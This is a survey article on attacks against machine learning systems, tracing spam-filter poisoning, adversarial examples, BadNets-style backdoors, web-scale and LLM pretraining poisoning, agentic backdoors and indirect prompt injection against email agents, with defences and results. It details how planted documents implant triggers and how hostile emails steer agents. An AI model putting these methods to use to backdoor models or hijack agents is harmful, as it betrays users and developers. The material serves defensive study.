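# Attacks on machine learning systems: from data poisoning to model extraction to the exploitation of AI agents

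## How a machine learning system can be attacked

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong results, reveal something private or stop working. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks, and some of its earliest problems came from the spam filters of 2004. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

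Criminals can also use ordinary hacking to break into the computers that run a model, for example by stealing a password or exploiting a programming error. The attacks in this history mostly go through parts of the system that are open by design: the data it learns from, the questions it answers and the messages it reads. In three overlapping phases, attackers and researchers corrupted training data, then used models' answers to copy the models and their data, and most recently attacked AI agents, which take actions through other software.

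### One system, from training data to actions

An email assistant might filter spam, answer questions about a mailbox, and draft, send or delete messages. Its spam filter is a model trained on old messages, the training data, each labeled spam or legitimate. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early general scheme of attacks on machine learning, treats a model as a function h(x; θ). The input x could be an email turned into a list of numbers, and the parameters θ are the adjustable numbers inside the model. During training, an algorithm adjusts θ so that the model's outputs match the labels with a small average error. After that, θ stays fixed and the model classifies new emails.

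The assistant reads and writes prose with a language model, a much larger model that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. Developers train it mostly on data gathered from the web, then tune it on smaller collections of example answers and human ratings so that it responds usefully to requests.

Outsiders can already reach the system during training. Anyone who publishes a web page may be writing training data for a language model, and anyone whose email passes through a self-updating spam filter supplies it with examples. Data poisoning is the planting or altering of examples to change what a model learns. Researchers had demonstrated it against worm detectors and spam filters by 2008. An attacker can also tamper with the model's parameters. Firms that build assistants commonly get the language model from a supplier, and a malicious supplier can provide one with a backdoor, which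 is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger.

Many finished models run on their provider's servers. Customers send inputs, called queries, and receive answers through an API (application programming interface). An attacker with an ordinary customer account may be able to collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, or to judge whether a particular record was in the training data, without seeing the model's parameters.

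The attacks described so far lead at worst to a bad answer or a leak. A language model becomes an AI agent when developers let it pursue a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions outside the model such as search, email or running code. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email agent into a language model that chooses the next step, a software framework that turns the choice into a tool call, and a mail service that executes the call. At each step the model works from a context C = (P, I, M, Ω), which consists of the developer's standing instructions P, the user's request I, the mailbox content M retrieved so far, and the available tools Ω. Anyone who emails the user can write part of M. Because the model receives instructions and mail in the same stream of text, it may follow a sentence in an email as if the user had typed it. An attack that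 exploits this is called indirect prompt injection.

Getting text in front of an agent is much easier than controlling what the agent does. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed about 460,000 submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which contestants tried to hijack an email assistant. To succeed fully, a hostile email had to reach the model, get past the defences and cause a tool call with the right destination and content. Defences caught about half of the submissions after retrieval. Another 47% got past the defences but caused no tool call, and 0.72% succeeded completely. That is still some 3,300 successes, and an email costs almost nothing to send. Because contestants were free to try anything, the percentage is a poor guide to what one skilled attacker would achieve.

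A hostile message can also take effect long after it arrives. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks on agents, places a trust boundary wherever content, authority or stored state passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. The email assistant has one such boundary between incoming mail and the model's context, and another between its memory of past sessions and the present session. Text from an email that the assistant saves to memory in one session can therefore steer it in a later one, even when the email itself is no longer in view.

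### Threat models

No system is secure against every possible attacker, so a claim of security means little without a description of the attacker. A threat model provides this description by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can access.

Computer security has long classified attackers' goals as violations of integrity, confidentiality or availability, and Papernot and colleagues applied this scheme to machine learning. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs the attacker chooses. For example, a spam message reaches the inbox, or the assistant forwards a contract to a stranger, which also breaches confidentiality. In their 2016 account, confidentiality concerned the model's parameters, which may be valuable property, and its training data, which may include patient records. For an agent, it also covers everything the agent can open, which in this example is the whole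 mailbox. Attacks on availability reduce the quality, speed or accessibility of the service, for instance through queries that consume an unusual amount of computing. Papernot and colleagues point out that availability is hard to define for a model in isolation and makes sense mainly for the system around it.

NIST's taxonomy adds misuse as a goal for attacks on systems that generate content. Here the attacker is often the user, who wants the model to produce something its developer has tried to block. One technique can serve several of the taxonomy's goals. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches eleven types of attack to eleven kinds of impact. Prompt injection leads to six of these impacts, more than any other type of attack, ranging from leaked internal data to the compromise of connected systems.

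Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know everything about the model and its training, while black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most submit queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they might know the model's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a commercial system, but researchers assume it because a defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge should also work against one who knows less.

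In practice, attacks differ most clearly in the access they require. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, or only the queries. For generative systems, the NIST taxonomy adds control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. Some attacks require more than one kind of access. For example, to exploit a backdoor in a conventional classifier through data poisoning, an attacker has to plant examples in the training data and later submit an input that contains the trigger.

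A full threat model can be short. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives one for model extraction, which means reconstructing a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers. The attacker is external, has black-box query access and aims to breach confidentiality, with lasting effect. Wu and colleagues assume a remote attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send mail to it, but has no control over the victim's device, password or mail server and cannot edit the user's request. The agent's permissions limit the damage. For example, an assistant that can only search and draft cannot send private mail to a stranger, even if a hostile message misleads it.

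Older threat models also set a numerical limit on the attacker, such as changing each pixel of an image by at most 8 steps out of 255, which made defences comparable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that work on language models has mostly dropped such limits, since any text might cause harm, and that researchers now struggle to tell whether one defence is better than another. This is a real loss, although the old limits were partly a convenience, since attackers such as spammers would not have respected them.

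### Evasion

Evasion, which has existed alongside all three phases but belongs to none of them, means crafting an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker doesn't need to interfere with training or extract anything from the model, and the attack can work on a system that has no tools. In 2004 researchers showed that simple spam filters, which add up evidence word by word, were vulnerable to evasion because a spammer could add innocent words until the total looked legitimate. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. One of the groups coined the term "adversarial example" for the result. Given an input x that the model classifies correctly, the attacker looks for the smallest change r such that h(x + r) = l, where h is the model and l is a wrong label the attacker has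 chosen. In images, r can be too small for a person to notice. Papernot and colleagues cite a fast version of this search whose altered images fooled an otherwise accurate handwritten-digit classifier 89.4% of the time.

An accurate model can fail this badly because accuracy is an average. Supervised learning theory bounds the expected error on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, but not the error on any single input. A model can therefore score close to 100% while being wrong throughout regions where ordinary inputs almost never fall, and attackers search for those regions. Data poisoning also exploits the assumption that training data and later inputs share a distribution, but it does so by changing the distribution from which the model learns.

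Evasion attacks outside the laboratory are often cruder than the mathematical methods studied in research. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some of them by people in masks.

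A developer can defend a model by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels, averaging its predictions over noisy copies of an input, or mathematically proving properties of its output. The first two methods reduce accuracy, and proofs require heavy computation. Many other defences looked sound until someone tried an adaptive attack, a test in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. One group got around 13 published defences in this way. Rando and colleagues regard even the narrow problem of small perturbations as largely unsolved, and *T-VSS* (2026) describes newer models that combine vision and language as highly vulnerable to such perturbations.

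### The three phases compared

The table sets out the three phases by the features that matter most for defence.

| Phase | Point of entry | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting what a model learns | Training data, or a ready-made model from a supplier | A way to plant or alter examples or parameters; for a backdoor, also a way to present the trigger later | Wrong outputs in general, on chosen inputs, or whenever the trigger appears | Those who collect the data, publish datasets, or supply and train models |
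| Copying a model or its data | The API | An account and, often, a large number of queries | An imitation of the model, some of its parameters, or facts about its training data | The provider that runs the API |
| Exploiting an agent | Anything the agent reads or loads: emails, web pages, tool descriptions, stored memory, add-ons | A way to put text or a component where the agent will meet it | Actions taken with the agent's permissions | The agent's developer, the suppliers of its tools, and whoever grants its permissions |

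The last column changes the most. A provider that suspects copying can limit queries, watch for odd patterns and return less detail, all on its own servers, though NIST warns that determined and well-funded attackers can get around such measures. Responsibility for an agent is spread more widely. Truong-Le and colleagues list developers, tool providers, add-on writers, operators of the registries that distribute add-ons, administrators and users, any of whom may control one boundary without seeing the others.

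Calling the phases generations is fair only as a description of where attention and incidents moved, because earlier kinds of attack continue. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange attacks on generative AI from direct prompt injection in 2022 to attacks on groups of agents from 2025, but they caution that the dates mark first appearances and that the levels can occur together. Earlier kinds of attack also appear among the 284 distinct attacks on agents that Truong-Le and colleagues drew from 98 sources. Manipulation of tools and their interfaces makes up the largest share, but two of the review's eight classes are poisoning and backdoors in a new setting. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise lists a backdoor in the underlying language model among the ways to attack an agent.

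*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that an attacker can poison an AI agent by corrupting the external data it consults while running. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the next round of training, and cleaning the training set doesn't prevent the attack. Copying a model also helps with other phases of an attack. An attacker who starts with black-box access can study a good copy as a white box and use it to prepare attacks on the original. Researchers evaded the security company Proofpoint's email protection in roughly this way, by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real one.

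Attention to attacks on machine learning systems has grown faster than the number of documented incidents. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, and lists only a few documented cases. For agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* still found relatively few documented operational incidents in September 2026, despite an extensive academic literature.

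## Poisoned training data before large language models, 2004 to 2022

A spam filter has to keep learning because spam keeps changing, and spammers send much of the mail it learns from. Research on data poisoning began with such systems, and by 2022 it had spread to image classifiers and to models that customers download ready-made.

### Spam filters that learn from spammers

In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, told a conference at MIT how one learning filter could help to beat another. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped to find the most effective words. This was strictly evasion, because the attack did not alter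 the target filter's training. Critics of statistical filters nonetheless spoke of "poisoning" them with random words. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) was still examining whether this happened at all.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues distinguished causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe a learner for information. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, which learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. An attacker could mistrain it to ignore a particular break-in, or cause so many errors that administrators switch it off. They warned that a system that trains continuously is especially exposed, because an attacker can shift it gradually, which is hard to notice.

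Attacks of this kind on worm detectors already existed. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes one against Autograph, a system that infers blocking rules from the traffic of suspicious machines. The attacker's machine first behaved badly enough to attract suspicion, then sent traffic resembling legitimate traffic, so Autograph inferred rules that blocked ordinary users.

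In 2008 the same group tested a causative attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could send the victim email but could not choose its label, and that the victim would correctly mark every attack message as spam. The messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, so a filter retrained on these correctly labeled messages learned to associate those words with spam. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, about 100 attack messages made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

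The way SpamBayes scores words explains why 1% of the messages could have such a large effect. A word's score is the share of spam messages that contain it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose a word appears in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam, so its score is 0. After 101 attack messages containing the word are added as spam, it appears in about 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to about 0.91 (ignoring a small correction for rare words). Most words are rare, so a hundred attack messages can outweigh all the earlier messages that contained them.

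The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the whole original dataset. Nelson and colleagues also tried a more efficient version, meant to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and assumed that the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target email. The attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 emails they tested.

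### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Overloading a filter with vocabulary works because of how that filter scores words. In 2012 researchers began to state the attacker's problem in a form that applies to many kinds of model. It has two levels, because the attacker chooses the planted data but the victim does the training. The attacker has to ask which planted data would do the most damage after the victim has trained on it as well as possible. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write this in a form that simplifies to:

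max over δ ∈ Δ of L(V, θ\*), where θ\* ∈ argmin over θ of ℒ(D ∪ D<sub>δ</sub>, θ)

Here D is the clean training data and D<sub>δ</sub> is the planted data, which the attacker can change by an amount δ within the permitted limits Δ. The right-hand part describes ordinary training, in which the victim finds the parameters θ\* with the smallest training error ℒ on all the data. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal, a large error L on clean examples V set aside to measure the damage. The two goals conflict, and even a small change to the planted data changes the parameters that training finds. With standard methods, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which Cinà and colleagues consider too slow for modern networks with millions of them.

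In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. They trained it on 100 images of handwritten digits to distinguish pairs such as 7 and 1. They then added one mislabelled image and adjusted its pixels to increase the classifier's error on 500 other images. In the runs they present, this image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The adjustments gradually made a planted 7 look like a 1, and the adjusted image did much more harm than a randomly mislabelled one.

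The result depends on the attacker knowing both the learning algorithm and the training data. Biggio and colleagues call this generally unrealistic, but note that an attacker could substitute similar data. The training set was also tiny. When they repeated the experiment with other random samples, the error grew steadily with the share of planted images but varied a good deal from run to run.

### Tay and other public cases

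In March 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive statements, because Microsoft had designed it to learn language from its conversations with them. Cinà and colleagues list Tay as a case of poisoning in practice, alongside similar failures of a Chinese and a Korean chatbot. They also mention extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures of portable ovens to make Google's image search return an antisemitic result. These incidents show that people will mistrain a public system if they can. They are weak evidence of how much planted data this takes, because nobody trained the same systems without that data for comparison.

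The best evidence of sustained, deliberate poisoning from this period again concerns spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the attacker in the SpamBayes experiment, these groups supplied false labels, using a button that Google provides for correcting the filter's mistakes.

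### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

Users notice when an attack ruins a mail filter, because their mail goes missing. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied backdoors, which leave a model's ordinary performance intact. The attacker was a company or individual who trained a neural network for a customer or published a trained network for others to adapt. Many users relied on such suppliers because training was expensive. The customer would test the network's accuracy on private data and accept the network if the result was good.

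In the first experiment, the trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. Gu and colleagues copied training images, gave each copy the trigger and a wrong label, added the copies to the training set, and trained the network as usual. They used the single pixel to try all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.9% of the images with the trigger.

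They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs trained on 8,612 images, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The detector's average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for one trained without the attack. It classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

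The backdoor also survived partial retraining. Gu and colleagues simulated a customer who adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining its final layers on clean data. The adapted network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs but 61.6% accurate when the trigger was present. For a network without the backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Strengthening the backdoor before retraining lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also reduced accuracy on clean signs somewhat. The customer's accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor, because a clean test set contains no triggers.

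Cinà and colleagues distinguish backdoors from two other kinds of poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning increases a model's errors overall, as in the SpamBayes dictionary attack and the experiment on digit pairs. Targeted poisoning causes errors only on specific inputs that the attacker chose in advance, such as the competitor's bid, and unlike a backdoor it needs no trigger. The two-level formula covers all three kinds if the attacker's goal is changed to match. For a backdoor, the goal is low error on clean inputs and the attacker's chosen answer on inputs that contain the trigger.

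Targeted poisoning doesn't require false labels either. In a method from 2018, the attacker makes tiny changes to an image so that a person still labels it correctly, but the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target image. A network trained on the altered image then tends to give the target the same label. The method worked when the victim retrained only the last part of a network but failed when the victim retrained the whole network, a limit that later methods overcame. Cinà and colleagues remain sceptical of many such results because researchers often tested an attack on the exact target image they had used to design it, whereas a camera would take a slightly different picture each time.

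### Robust statistics

The simplest defence against planted data is to use calculations that a few extreme values cannot move very far. An attacker can move an average anywhere, however, because each value contributes in proportion to its size. If 1,000 clean measurements average 0 and an attacker adds 50 measurements of 10, the new average is 500 / 1,050, or about 0.48. If the attacker plants values of 1,000 instead, the average is about 48.

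Planted values have a limited effect on the median, the middle value when all the measurements are sorted. Fifty extra values at the top shift the middle by only 25 places, to roughly the 525th of the clean measurements. If the clean measurements follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the median is then about 0.06, whether the planted values are 10 or 1,000. To control the median fully, the attacker must plant about as many values as there are clean ones.

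The bell curve assumption matters because it puts many clean values close to the centre. If half of the clean measurements were −5 and the other half 5, they would still centre on 0, but the same 50 planted values would move the median to 5. Errors also accumulate when data have many dimensions. A separate median in each of 10,000 dimensions can be off by 0.06 in every one, which puts the combined estimate about 6 units from the true centre.

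Training a model minimises its average error over all examples, so an unusual example can have a large influence, as it can on any average. Robust training methods limit that influence. Barreno and colleagues had already suggested a simple version in 2006, a penalty on complicated models that restricts how closely a model can follow its data. They recognised that the penalty also reduces the influence of honest data. A spam filter that barely reacts to new examples resists poisoning but is slow to learn about new kinds of spam.

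### Filtering and certified defences

Filtering means removing suspicious examples before training. In the example above, deleting every value more than 3 units from the centre would remove all 50 planted values of 10 and about three legitimate ones. But an attacker who knows this threshold can plant values of 2.9, which all pass the filter and move the average by about 0.14. The filter therefore reduces the damage by more than two thirds but does not eliminate it. Cinà and colleagues describe a real attack of this sort, in which the planted examples were close together so that an outlier detector would not flag them.

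Nelson and colleagues screened training emails by their effect on the spam filter instead of their appearance. They trained small test versions of SpamBayes with and without each suspect email, then compared the results on 50 other messages. Each dictionary attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A threshold between the two caught all the attack emails and no others. The method failed against the focused attack because a defender can measure harm only on emails already available, and this attack's damage appears only when the target email arrives.

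Google's measures, as Bursztein describes them, were less elegant and probably easier to run at scale. They included limiting how many training examples each user could contribute, comparing a new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring the new one to pass a carefully chosen set of test cases before release. The contribution limit helps even when nobody can tell which examples are malicious, but attackers can get around it by acquiring more accounts.

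None of this helps a customer who receives a finished network from a dishonest supplier, because the customer never sees the real training data. Some defenders instead search the network for a small pattern that reliably changes its answers, which may be the trigger. Defences that work after training need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). By 2022 there were around fifty defences against triggers that are a fixed patch in an image, but only eleven against more natural triggers, such as sunglasses on a face. Researchers had tested only about one defence in six against more than one kind of trigger.

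A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. One approach divides the training data into many separate subsets, trains a model on each, and uses the prediction that gets the most votes. Suppose 70 of 100 models classify a picture as a stop sign and 30 as a speed-limit sign. Each planted example can be in only one subset, so 19 planted examples can change at most 19 votes, and the stop sign still wins by at least 51 to 49. The proof holds for any planted examples, including ones designed with full knowledge of the defence.

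The guarantee holds only if the defender trains the models honestly and no example affects which subset another goes into. The attacker must also stay within the limit, since 20 planted examples could be enough to tie the vote. Even then, the answer may be wrong, because the proof shows only that poisoning cannot change it. Accuracy also tends to fall, because each of the 100 models learns from only 1% of the data.

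### The percentage assumption

Most of this research measured an attacker's power as a share of the training data. The practice goes back at least to 1993, when Michael Kearns and Ming Li worked out limits on the error that an attacker could cause by controlling a given fraction of the training set. In 2017 Gu and colleagues observed that work on poisoning typically assumed an attacker who could influence "some fixed proportion of the training data". Their backdoor in a digit-recognition model worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. Cinà and colleagues sorted attacks by whether they used up to 10%, up to 30%, or more than 30% of the data. They considered small fractions the most realistic, because an attacker can rarely control much of a dataset gathered from many people.

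The effect of planted values on an average depends on their share of the data rather than their number. Fifty planted values of 10 move the average of 1,000 clean values by 0.48, but the average of a million by only 0.0005. This suggested that models would become safer as their datasets grew. To control 1% of the data, an attacker would need 100 emails in a set of 10,000, which anyone can send, but ten million pages in a set of a billion web pages.

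The argument is weaker for backdoors. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner they used for the trigger was dark in every clean image, so the network learned nothing from those images about a bright pixel there. Adding more clean images of the same kind would not have changed that. Even so, at the end of this period researchers usually believed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, and they carried this belief over to language models. In a 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor in language models of every size tested.

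## Poisoned data for large language models, 2023 to 2026

Language models revived the threat of data poisoning because developers train them largely on text that anyone can publish. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses far more web pages than people could check, while the later tuning, or post-training, uses smaller and more carefully chosen collections. An attacker doesn't have to break into a system to poison pretraining, but the planted text has to enter the dataset, get past the developer's filters, and change the model in a way that lasts through post-training. Research since 2023 has mostly tested these steps separately.

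### Getting into the dataset

Earlier papers on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether this was true of the large datasets in actual use. Many collections of captioned images are too big to distribute as files, or raise copyright and privacy problems. Their publishers therefore distribute a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later users download from it.

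At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each, would have cost about $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains that had hosted images in these collections and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. This attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

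Text datasets have a similar weakness when they rely on periodic snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. A malicious edit to Wikipedia that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in the snapshot even if editors soon undo it on the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with good timing could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits to test this, and the estimate does not account for account blocking or limits on how fast one person can edit. They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison the data. They found only a domain speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

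Both weaknesses can be partly fixed with little effort. A publisher can list a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that users can discard altered images. Six datasets adopted this, but the check can also discard usable images. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, and many of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot back for a day. Of the edits that editors eventually revert, they undo 50% within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Neither remedy works for the web as a whole, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to correct it.

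### A fixed number of documents

Researchers who planted text in pretraining data at first measured it as a share of the total, as earlier work on poisoning had. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of four attacks to measurably affect the model after post-training. The simplest attack needed only 0.001%.

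In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data and ran every combination three times.

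The planted documents taught the models a simple backdoor, producing gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably create a backdoor at any size.

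The effect was similar but not identical across model sizes. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts showing that 250 documents affected the smallest models least. Their final increase was about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest sizes. With 500 documents, the results largely overlapped across sizes.

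A planted document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of their data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that data would have had to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents, roughly 620 times as many. For the smallest models, which normally trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%. The attack was no weaker on the largest models than on the smallest, even though the planted share was more than twenty times smaller.

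As with the bright-pixel trigger in images, clean data that never contains the trigger does little to weaken a backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Success depended on how many planted examples the model had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. A third experiment planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. The backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

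The pretraining result has limits. It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, but this is of little use to most attackers. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the planted examples had been mixed into the data. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they state that they demonstrated no complete attack. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main obstacle is getting a chosen page into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

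### From a web page to a finished model

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would get that far. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the training data for language models. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When the researchers inserted text into saved copies of those pages, the software that extracts plain text kept it in 71.9% of cases. Only 5.5% of the pages that remained then passed an openly published set of filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance is the product of the three:

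0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The estimated rate may be too high, because live sites can have spam protection that doesn't show up in a saved page. Combining the rate with the threshold of 250 documents is also risky. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, and neither group tested whether 250 passages that short would be enough.

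Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with planted comparisons that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. After clean post-training of both models, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after post-training, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

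The opposite happened with a backdoor aimed at AI agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They then post-trained each model on clean data in three stages, turning it into an agent that could run commands on a computer. When a prompt contained a trigger that could occur in an ordinary request, the smallest model ran the attacker's chosen command in 13.1% of tests, the middle one in 51.9% and the largest in 92.7%. Without the trigger, the models almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

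In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. That is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor would work in a single encounter. The attack was also much weaker with a rare trigger that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent, succeeding on 10.5% of prompts at the largest size. In one series of single training runs with that kind of trigger, cutting the planted share from 0.1% to 0.0005% reduced success from 20.0% to 1.4% of prompts. Even the lower share meant 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that were enough for gibberish, so harmful actions may need much more planted text.

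Post-training weakened the effect more in larger models in one study and less in the other. This may be partly because a preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which post-training can correct, whereas clean post-training data doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger and so doesn't train the model to stop responding to it. Neither group tested this explanation, and backdoors don't always survive post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in one stage of post-training that a later, clean stage deactivated in models of three sizes. The clean stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Hu and colleagues used the same method as their second stage, but it left their backdoor almost unchanged.

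### Medical misinformation

Planted text can also do harm without a trigger, by making false claims more common in a model's answers to everyone. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this by adding false, AI-written articles to a widely used training dataset. They produced 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, which quotes the paper. In one experiment, replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from about 2,000 articles increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

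That increase is modest, but ordinary quality checks would have missed it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, summarising the experiment, notes that the poisoned models scored the same as before on standard language benchmarks. A hospital that chose a model by its test scores would therefore not have detected the poisoning.

Alber and colleagues also built a safeguard that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between such things as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The approach suits medicine, where much of the relevant knowledge already exists in structured form, better than a field like political history. Its great advantage is that nobody has to find the false articles in the training data first. *Cybersecurity of Large Language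 Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review written for health systems, describes expert screening of datasets this size as impractical and prohibitively expensive.

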